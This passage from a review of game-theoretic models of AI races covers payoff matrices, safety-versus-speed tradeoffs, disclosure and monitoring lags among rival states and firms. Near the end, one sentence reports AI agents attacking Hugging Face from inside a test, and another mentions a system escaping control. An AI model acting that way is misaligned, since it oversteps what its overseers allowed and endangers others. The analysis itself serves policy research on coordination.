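The last row is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters. By that standard, the dangers of a race, which take up the longest part of their paper, don't change the game, because lowering the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 still leaves it above the payoff of waiting while the other side races. The game changes because doubts about a decisive win make racing alone no better than mutual restraint, and the benefits of cooperation then make mutual restraint the better outcome.

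A sceptic would attack that last step. The extra 2 points represent benefits such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, which a country gets only if cooperation works, and the two sides disagree about whether it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt more directly by also applying the dangers to a lone racer. If the value of racing alone fell from 3 to 2, restraint would come out ahead without the extra points.

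They also leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will. One reason is that extinction may be much worse than defeat. If extinction is bad enough, and a second racer makes it more likely, the country would rather wait while its rival races than join the race, and the last row becomes harmony.

### Four strategic worlds

The models so far treat the two countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a follower, which they call the Frontrunner and the Laggard. Each state either races or pauses, and the result depends on four quantities:

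- Δ, the capability gap, which is 0 if the two are level.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, technological uncertainty, which makes the result depend less on the gap.

A winner that has paused carries no risk of catastrophe. The 15 percent risk for a winner that has raced comes from opinion surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe on this scale.

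A state's payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own level of safety and r its rival's, each 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. If both states do the same, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability gap. With σ at 0.1, this raises its chance of beating an equal from 50 to 82 percent.

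The appendix derives the values of C at which each state changes its mind. Let L be the rival's chance of winning when both do the same. Against a pausing rival, a state pauses if C is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

Against a racing rival, it pauses if C is at least

(0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to divide the possibilities into four worlds. In Preemption the only equilibrium is a race, and in Safe Harmony it is a joint pause. Trust has both equilibria, as a stag hunt does. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races. The paper presents the worlds as charts, but a few values from the formulas are easier to read. These are the ranges of C for each world when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1:

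| World | Level rivals | Leader has a 73% chance | Leader has an 88% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None |
| Subversion | None | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

For a joint pause to hold between level states, losing control has to be only 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A large lead removes the trust problem but gives the follower a reason to race. The leader is content to pause, because it would still win 62 percent of the time against a racing follower. The follower has little hope of winning unless it races while the leader is being careful. Subversion appears once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79 percent.

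This makes the follower harder to bring into a deal than the leader, as in Gan's example. Both results depend on a joint pause leaving the lead unchanged.

A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched rivals can sustain one once C reaches 0.8. Uncertainty has a similar effect. With σ at 0.2, a side that races while its equal pauses raises its chance of winning to only 68 percent. A joint pause can therefore hold once C reaches about 0.8, and it is the only equilibrium when C is above 2.2.

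In the model, more danger makes states more willing to pause together but much less willing to pause alone, because one number sets both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. If a race carries a 30 percent risk, the Trust world for level rivals stretches from 0.6 to about 21.

The model has two weaknesses that favour a pause. First, a state that "pauses" can still build superintelligence. When both states pause, one of them still gets there, with no risk, and a state that pauses alone can still beat one that races. If pausing meant stopping, a lone pauser could never win, yet it would face the same 15 percent risk from its rival's AI as if it had raced. A state whose rival raced would therefore race too whenever winning was worth anything, and Subversion and Safe Harmony would disappear. Second, σ is supposed to cover the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence, but somebody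 always wins in the formula, so σ really measures luck.

Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and government actions since 2023 to argue that states see C as rising. Aschenbrenner's reply applies here too, because C is a ratio. A government that becomes more impressed with AI may raise its estimate of the prize as fast as its estimate of the danger, which would leave C unchanged.

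### RAND's games

Two papers from RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American government, start from a prisoner's dilemma and examine how countries could escape it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. That country gets the larger benefits, the other still gains something from using the technology, and acceleration makes the system riskier.

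Countries are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downsides of accelerating. If the downsides are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because somebody always builds the technology in this model, we can't use it to judge whether a pause would hold. It fits shared safety standards better, since those concern how carefully to build.

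Root models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, played once, cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which usually helps cooperation because players can punish cheating in later rounds. Conditions for cooperation appear only in the last version, where the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time.

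The two RAND papers and their critics disagree less than their titles suggest. All of them find that a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible. None of them measures how large the danger or the prize looks to decision-makers in Washington and Beijing, so any claim about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is still a guess.

### Why the label matters

Negotiators can use the type of game to work out what an agreement has to do. In a stag hunt, each side already prefers to comply if the other does, so the agreement has to assure each side that the other will comply. Inspections, shared information and a record of kept promises can be enough. Katzke and Futerman go further and suggest that two governments might need only to convince each other that they are rational.

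In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance makes things worse for the side that gives it. The agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty larger than the 0.7 that a cheater gains from a breakout in Gan's example. This turns the game into a stag hunt, in which the parties still need assurance.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right and the race is a prisoner's dilemma, there may be no treaty that works. Their case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on their claim that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

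In chicken, each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, because the other then prefers to yield. A government therefore has a reason to announce that nobody can stop the race, whether or not it believes this. In harmony, each country would stop on its own once it had good evidence of the danger.

The United States and China may also be playing different games. Suppose China's payoffs are those of a stag hunt and the United States' those of a prisoner's dilemma. The United States would race whatever China did, and China would race because the United States did, so the only equilibrium is one in which both race. Proving to the United States that China was complying would not change this, and China would be right not to trust an American promise until the United States had less to gain by breaking it.

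## Trading safety for speed: what rivals know and how much winning matters

A country or company that stays in the race still has to decide how careful to be. For example, it can test a system for another three months or release it now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a firm that delays for tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Much of the later work on this choice starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

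### Care as a handicap

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

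Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In Gan's example, having control is worth 5 and surviving under the rival's control is worth 1. The loser gets a fifth of what the winner gets, so 1 − e is 0.2 and e is 0.8.

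The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, skill and resources mostly determine who wins. If µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins, and in equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. Suppose two teams, with e = 0.8 and µ = 1, know neither their own capability nor each other's. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and winning is worth 0.8s more to it than losing. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when 0.8s = 0.5, so both teams choose s = 0.625 and the risk of disaster is 37.5 percent.

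If each team knows its own capability c but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = c/1.8. A team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.5 and a team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.33, so the stronger team wins with a 50 percent risk of disaster. The weaker team cuts safety more because it would probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own win riskier. This brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut. Even a team with the highest possible capability therefore chooses only 0.56.

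If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters, and the leader sets its safety level at the gap divided by 0.8. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, that is 0.375. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.075, and it gets just as much by letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075). If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. If the follower's capability is 0.8, the leader's safety drops to 0.125. If the follower's capability is 0.1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

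For n teams, the general results are:

| What the teams know | Safety chosen, up to a maximum of 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | µ/(en) |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Gap between the top two, divided by e (the leader's choice) |

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could hand out gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
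| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Less enmity and a larger µ always reduce the risk. More teams usually raise it, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. At enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because careless teams are weak ones, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

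Ignorance is always safest in the model, but no treaty can make a state forget how capable it is, so the comparison that matters for policy is between the last two columns. There, as the paper's own discussion acknowledges, disclosure reduces the danger in an unequal race but increases it in a close one. Armstrong and colleagues' summary of their result, that information increases the danger, is therefore too simple.

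Under the same formulas, disclosure helps both sides when the gap in capability is wide and hurts both when it is narrow. A leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if capabilities are secret, and a higher level if they are public and the gap is more than 0.4. The follower gets a fifth of the value of the leader's safety, so it gains or loses with the leader. But neither side knows how wide the gap is until both have disclosed their capabilities.

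### When luck can beat a lead

In that model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. It uses the same formula for the chance of winning as Roussel and colleagues' model, but with the lead in score instead of the capability gap and m instead of 1/σ. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and 99 percent if m is 50. The paper calls m "decisiveness", but in arguments about racing that word usually refers to how much more the winner gets than the loser, which in this model is enmity. "Predictability" is a less confusing name for m.

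When neither state knows its rival's capability, a more predictable race is always more dangerous (unless there is no risk at all), because each state can rely on gaining something by cutting corners on safety. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher when luck plays no part than when it decides everything. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply as the race becomes more predictable, then dips slightly once m, the measure of predictability, passes about 20.

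Whether openness makes the race safer also depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the main example (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. As luck matters more, two states that know they are evenly matched quickly stop cutting corners, because a little extra speed no longer settles the race. Under secrecy, a weak state keeps taking risks because it expects to be behind. The added risk from openness above m = 6 is small in this example and disappears as m grows without limit, when the formulas above give a risk of about 49 percent under both public and private knowledge.

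The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more predictable. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily and went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity would explain the spending and risk-taking just as well.

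They offer four more cases for what states know about each other:

| | Rivals close together | Rivals far apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's hidden nuclear programme: no race | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Non-nuclear states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: little risk |

In the missile case, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about mass-producing missiles, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. There is only one case for each cell, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile race was also largely about building more weapons, while the model is about how carefully a state develops a new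 one.

The paper then drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If each side runs dangerous tests along the way, the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, and each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. When e is 0.9, neither state knows its capability, and both contribute equally to overall safety, each takes only 55 percent of the care it otherwise would. This is worrying for AI because a follower's system could escape control before the leader finishes.

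In the model, states also take more care when a disaster would be worse for them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this describes democracies, citing evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. A democracy racing an autocracy would still cut its precautions because its rival does.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

A state that isn't sure its system is safe can also wait and learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which two states climb through three levels of knowledge about a technology, with a fixed chance of moving up in each period. Each period, a state also decides whether to deploy the technology and which version to use. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A version one level below its knowledge is weaker but safer. At the third level, the technology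 is safe and certain to work. A win is worth 0, a loss −e and a disaster −1.

If two states tied at the second level both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. If an attempt with the weaker version would end the race with probability p and cause a disaster with probability d, it reduces the expected loss by pe/2 and adds d, so it is worth making if pe is greater than 2d. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.05, the tied states wait until the technology is safe only if e is no more than 0.2.

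A follower at the first level has a harder choice, because it can only build a version it barely understands. It deploys that version if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a decent chance of making it work. The race then becomes safer if the follower catches up, since it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better. If the follower only moderately wants to avoid losing, or its technology is poor, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove these results for certain ranges of risk and for progress that is either slow enough or fast enough, and their calculations suggest the results hold more widely.

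A close race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public, but it can be safer than an unequal race in Stafford and colleagues' model. The models differ in what a follower gains by catching up. In the first, capability adds to a team's score but doesn't improve its knowledge of safety, while in the second, the knowledge that makes a state more capable also makes it safer. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the research that produces stronger systems also shows how to control them. If it doesn't, helping a follower catch up only makes the race closer.

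A leader facing a desperate follower may also deploy early, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Other countries might then make things safer by helping the follower catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues mention both options but would rather reduce enmity. *The IAEA Solution* examines a related bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries if the follower stays out of the race.

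Their most surprising result is that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, e is 0.3 and the older version carries a 5 percent risk. If the newest version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither the leader nor the follower deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the older version. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy their newest version at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Below about 17 percent, further cuts don't change what either side deploys, so each one makes a disaster less likely.

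This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more chances when each one becomes safer. It is most likely to cancel the benefit of safety research between rivals who are less hostile to each other, because they had been cautious. Bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous systems, in which case any safety improvement helps. The result gives a government some reason to hold back a partial safety advance until it is large enough. But the government would need to know where the thresholds are, and nobody knows that for AI.

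A firm can also gain by waiting if its rival's mistakes are visible. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy too early in order to be first, or wait too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### How many racers, and with how much money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has firms divide a budget between speed and safety instead of choosing a safety level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

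There is also a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. In smaller markets, firms expect the benefit of reaching the goal to outweigh the risk. Giving each firm more resources always means the goal is reached sooner, but the effect on how dangerous this is reverses at the critical size. A cap on compute would therefore cause a delay in any market, but whether it raised or lowered the eventual danger would depend on the number of firms. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

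In Gan's model of competing companies, having more companies also makes each of them race harder, as long as splitting the industry doesn't by itself change the total hazard. This favours a joint project over separate national ones. None of these models includes the danger of concentrating power in one project.

### Making victory worth less

Regimes that limit speed or require precautions don't change the prize. Others reduce the gap between winning and losing, giving everyone less reason to hurry. The formulas above can be used to compare the two approaches, with Gan's values of 5 for control and 1 for survival without it, and leaving out costs. In this example, the leader's capability is 0.9, the follower's is 0.6, and both know this. A prize-sharing treaty that moves one unit from the winner to the loser lowers e from 0.8 to 0.5.

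| Regime | Chance of a safe outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 37.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Shared prize | 60% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Full precautions, enforced | 100% | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 100% | 4 | 2 |

The leader gains by giving away a fifth of its prize, because the follower then has less reason to undercut it and the leader can be more careful. This stops being true once the gap exceeds 0.64, when the leader is fairly safe anyway. Both sides prefer any of the three treaties to no agreement, but they rank the treaties differently. The leader likes enforced precautions best, since it still wins. The follower would rather have a share of the prize than safety rules if it could have only one.

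The table makes enforced precautions look better than they are, because it assumes that they remove all the risk and that inspectors can check them. It also assumes that the loser believes the promise of a share. Still, the pattern helps explain why a follower might see a safety treaty as a way to lock in the leader's victory.

Prize sharing works better when capabilities are public. Averaged over all capabilities with µ at 1, the same treaty cuts the risk from 59 to 42 percent if the states know each other's strength, but only from 63 to 56 percent if they don't. When capabilities are secret, a weak state still skimps on safety because it expects to be behind.

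*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends combining prize sharing with liability for developers. Its model assumes that coming second means certain doom, so a state will take even a slim chance of surviving as the winner, and a larger catastrophe would not deter it. This result depends on the assumption, because a government that expects to survive a rival's victory has more to lose by racing.

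Another way to shrink the prize is to make it impossible to get ahead. In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. The gap between these probabilities has two causes: the contest for the prize and the hazard that companies impose on each other. Removing the contest first closes more than nine-tenths of the gap, and the contest's share averaged over both orders of removal is 65 percent. If every company published its capability findings immediately, the contest would disappear, and each company would bear all the hazard that its own research added. Companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule on their own. In reality, they would publish late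 and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

Safety audits don't have this effect, because companies still gain just as much from speed. Even a rule that made every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety would leave the risk in Gan's model at 54 percent. This is a weakness of common standards, at least when they don't limit pace.

Under the first model, Plan A looks dangerous because many developers would be at about the same level and could see each other's progress. But the plan would also have them publish their methods, which weakens competition between them, and would keep them all below a ceiling. If the ceiling failed but the openness remained, rivals would know exactly how close they were and how much they could gain from a small cut in safety.

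### One move and no reply

The main objection to most of these models is that each side chooses only once. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can know how capable its rival is, but it can't watch the rival cut corners and respond. Fudenberg and Koh make this criticism in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and describe the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as an extension of the same static game. Stafford and colleagues allow many moves but consider only strategies that depend on current levels of knowledge, so a state can't punish its rival for earlier recklessness.

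The finding that openness can be dangerous depends especially on whether the race is a single move or continues. In a one-move race, news that a rival is close only gives a company a reason to cut corners. When the race continues, openness also lets a company see that its rival has slowed down and do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information may help once agreements are possible, because each state can make its own restraint depend on what the other does.

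## Restraint among rivals who share the risk of disaster

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers each model two firms that compete for profit and can respond to each other's moves. A disaster would put both firms out of business, and no treaty or regulator restrains them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can slow down and speed up again at any time, while in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart.

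### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in institutions' readiness, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. Disaster can't strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it hasn't struck yet. A firm that paces stays exactly on the threshold, moving at speed g.

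Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it races and its rival stands still, and a racing rival reduces that rate by 1. Safety advances at half racing speed (g = 0.5), and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a decade, the rates of 2, 1 and 3 are 20, 10 and 30 percent a year.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, so each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at 1 but disaster may end them, so each firm is worth 1/(2 + h), where h is the hazard above the threshold. The same arithmetic gives the value of racing or pacing alone, if each firm sets its speed once and never changes it:

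| Hazard | Racing alone | Both pace | Both race | Pacing alone | Game if neither can respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt |

At a hazard of 0.8, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.36 if both race, but a firm that races while the other paces gets 0.43. Each firm would like that higher payoff, but if the other sees it racing at once and races too, it ends up worse off than if it had kept pacing. Both firms can therefore keep pacing by using a grim trigger, which means pacing for as long as the other does and racing forever once it doesn't. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

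Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem divides hazards into three regions:

- Below 0.5, firms race. They would rather race together than pace together, so no threat can make them pace forever.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

Racing instead of pacing adds 0.5 to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which is worth the risk only if the hazard is below 0.5. If the rival will race anyway, racing adds 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 to a firm's own growth, so the firm keeps racing up to a hazard of 1.0. Above that, a firm with even a slight lead would rather slow to the threshold for a while and be safe, though its rival gains on it.

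In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a leader on the threshold is 0.1 units of capability ahead. If the leader paces until the follower draws level and the follower then races on, the leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the follower joins it in pacing, their formula gives the leader 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will join it. A failed attempt lowers the leader's payoff only slightly because its lead is small and it can resume racing.

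In that example, the real hazard grows as capability runs further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth the same as it is under the growing one. The real hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold, reaching 3.2 after one unit of time in a race. The effective hazard is only 0.9 because impatient firms give little weight to profits that far off, so they behave as if the danger were smaller.

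Even where the model allows restraint, it may do so only early, because firms already well above the threshold may not wait for safety to catch up. Their existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, and they give up growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.8, two evenly matched firms prefer to wait only if safety will catch up within about 0.1 units of time, which is a year if the unit is a decade. If it would take longer, they do better by continuing to race, however much they trust each other.

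Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth. At a hazard of 0.3, firms race if g is 0.5, either outcome is possible if g is 0.75, and only pacing is possible if g is 0.9. But safety work that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of the threshold has the opposite effect. If it cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.3, firms that would have paced now race, and their eventual risk of disaster rises from zero to near certainty. This is a more extreme form of the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found.

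### Models the rival can't see

A grim trigger works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, but AI companies build and use models before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between a firm developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see the model only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create risk.

A firm that stops pacing can now race unseen for the length of the lag. At a hazard of 0.8, racing is worth 0.36 to the firm with no lag and almost 0.43 with a very long one. Pacing is worth 0.40, and racing becomes worth more than that once the lag exceeds about 0.35. A lag of that length gives the firm a lead of 0.17, which keeps its profits 19 percent higher than in an even race until disaster strikes. So at this hazard, pacing can last only if internal models stay hidden for no more than about 0.35 units of time, which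 is three and a half years if the rates in the example are per decade and about four months if they are per year.

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. Under the formula, the longest tolerable lag is 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.87 for a hazard of 0.95, with no limit once the hazard reaches 1.0. Below a hazard of 0.5, no amount of openness is enough to sustain restraint.

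They suggest that a company could gain by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, report on its internal models, because its rivals would then have less reason to fear a hidden lead. This makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because in this version of the model a joint race remains an equilibrium however short the lag. The model also treats an AI system as harmless until deployment, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

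### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop. Danger comes only from pushing the technology forward, as if there were a tripwire at an unknown point ahead. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If only one has stopped, the danger continues and that firm loses some of its profits to the other.

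When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, the final level of technology always falls between two limits. The lower limit is the level at which a monopolist would stop, because the last firm in the race has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist would.

The upper point is where a firm would stop if it believed that its rival would stay at its current level. That belief makes progress look as profitable as it could be for a firm in a close race, because a rival that never advances can't win anything back. If a firm would stop even with that belief, then each firm knows that the other will stop as soon as it does, so neither needs to go on. The argument also holds for more than two firms.

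Restraint of this kind means only that the race ends eventually, and in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples the upper point comes late. Two firms compete for shares of a growing market. Progress raises the size of the market at a rate of 0.3, and pulling ahead of a level rival wins market share at a rate of 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. The firms stop once the hazard reaches 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, after about 3.5 units. By then, there is a 78 percent chance that disaster has already struck. If the market were always split evenly, the firms would stop after 1.0 unit, when that chance is 22 percent.

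### Slow news and little trust

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the delays are long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though the firms may still manage to stop.

In the paper's main example, the hazard is 1, meaning disaster comes after one unit of time on average, and this risk already outweighs the profit from further progress. Each firm is worth 10 if both stop immediately and 1.18 if both race forever. Because the difference is so large, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay exceeds 15 units. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so both hold out for a while. If detection is fast enough, the average extra progress from holding out is at most roughly proportional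 to the detection delay.

A more serious problem is that a firm may doubt whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or "crazy", meaning that it never stops, and that neither knows which the other is. When the average delay is two units, their formulas give three zones of trust:

- If each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
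- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop together at once, or they may race forever.
- Above 17 percent, a firm is willing to stop first, so there is a limit on how often two rational firms race forever. If each thinks the other is as likely as not to be rational, the chance is at most about 4 percent.

These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If that advantage were smaller, firms would need much more trust. "Crazy" is also a poor description of the rivals that matter most in practice, because a rational company will never stop if it thinks the danger is small. Trust here therefore includes confidence that the rival sees the same danger.

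Faster detection can then do harm before it helps. Take two firms that each see an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. One plan is for both to stop on an agreed date. The other is for one to stop first and hope that its rival follows when the news arrives. The table gives the expected payoffs:

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
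| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3, each firm does best by stopping on the date. Racing on until it confirms that its rival has stopped would protect a firm against a rival that never stops, but if the rival did stop, the firm would have risked disaster for a long time without gaining anything. With a delay of 1, confirmation comes sooner, and racing on until then is the better choice. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops on the date. Neither will stop first, because racing forever is worth more than stopping first (1.18 against 1.07), so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. With a delay of 0.5, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever.

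At this level of trust, the agreed stop fails when the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Even then, the theory guarantees little. At a delay of 0.5, the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90 percent, and with instant news it is still 30 percent. If two firms barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could therefore cause their simultaneous stop to fail. Inspectors would avoid this problem if they also raised trust.

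How much of this applies to AI depends on whether a company that stops can start again. In the newer version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh justify assuming that it can't by citing the cost of rebuilding its teams and infrastructure. That reasoning fits a company that leaves the business better than one that pauses, which might keep its staff and chips. If a company can resume, it loses less by being the only one to stop, so it needs less trust in its rivals to try. The ability to resume also removes the upper limit on how far the technology goes. Companies could hold each other to an early stop by threatening to resume, but the same threats could keep a race going past the point where it would otherwise have ended.

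### What a rival can do and what it is doing

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing how capable a rival is can make a one-move race more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same knowledge helps firms hold back, because they receive repeated reports and can also see whether the rival has sped up since the last one.

An agreement could try to encourage restraint without telling rivals how close they are. For instance, an evaluator could tell a company's rivals whether it has kept to an agreed pace, but not how capable its systems are. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's willingness to wait depends on how far behind its rival is, so some firms would want to know the gap before agreeing.

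### More rivals and unknown dangers

The United States alone has more than two frontier companies, and each additional company might not stop. If a company has five rivals and is 90 percent sure that each will stop, independently of the others, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also models two players and lists this as one of its limitations.

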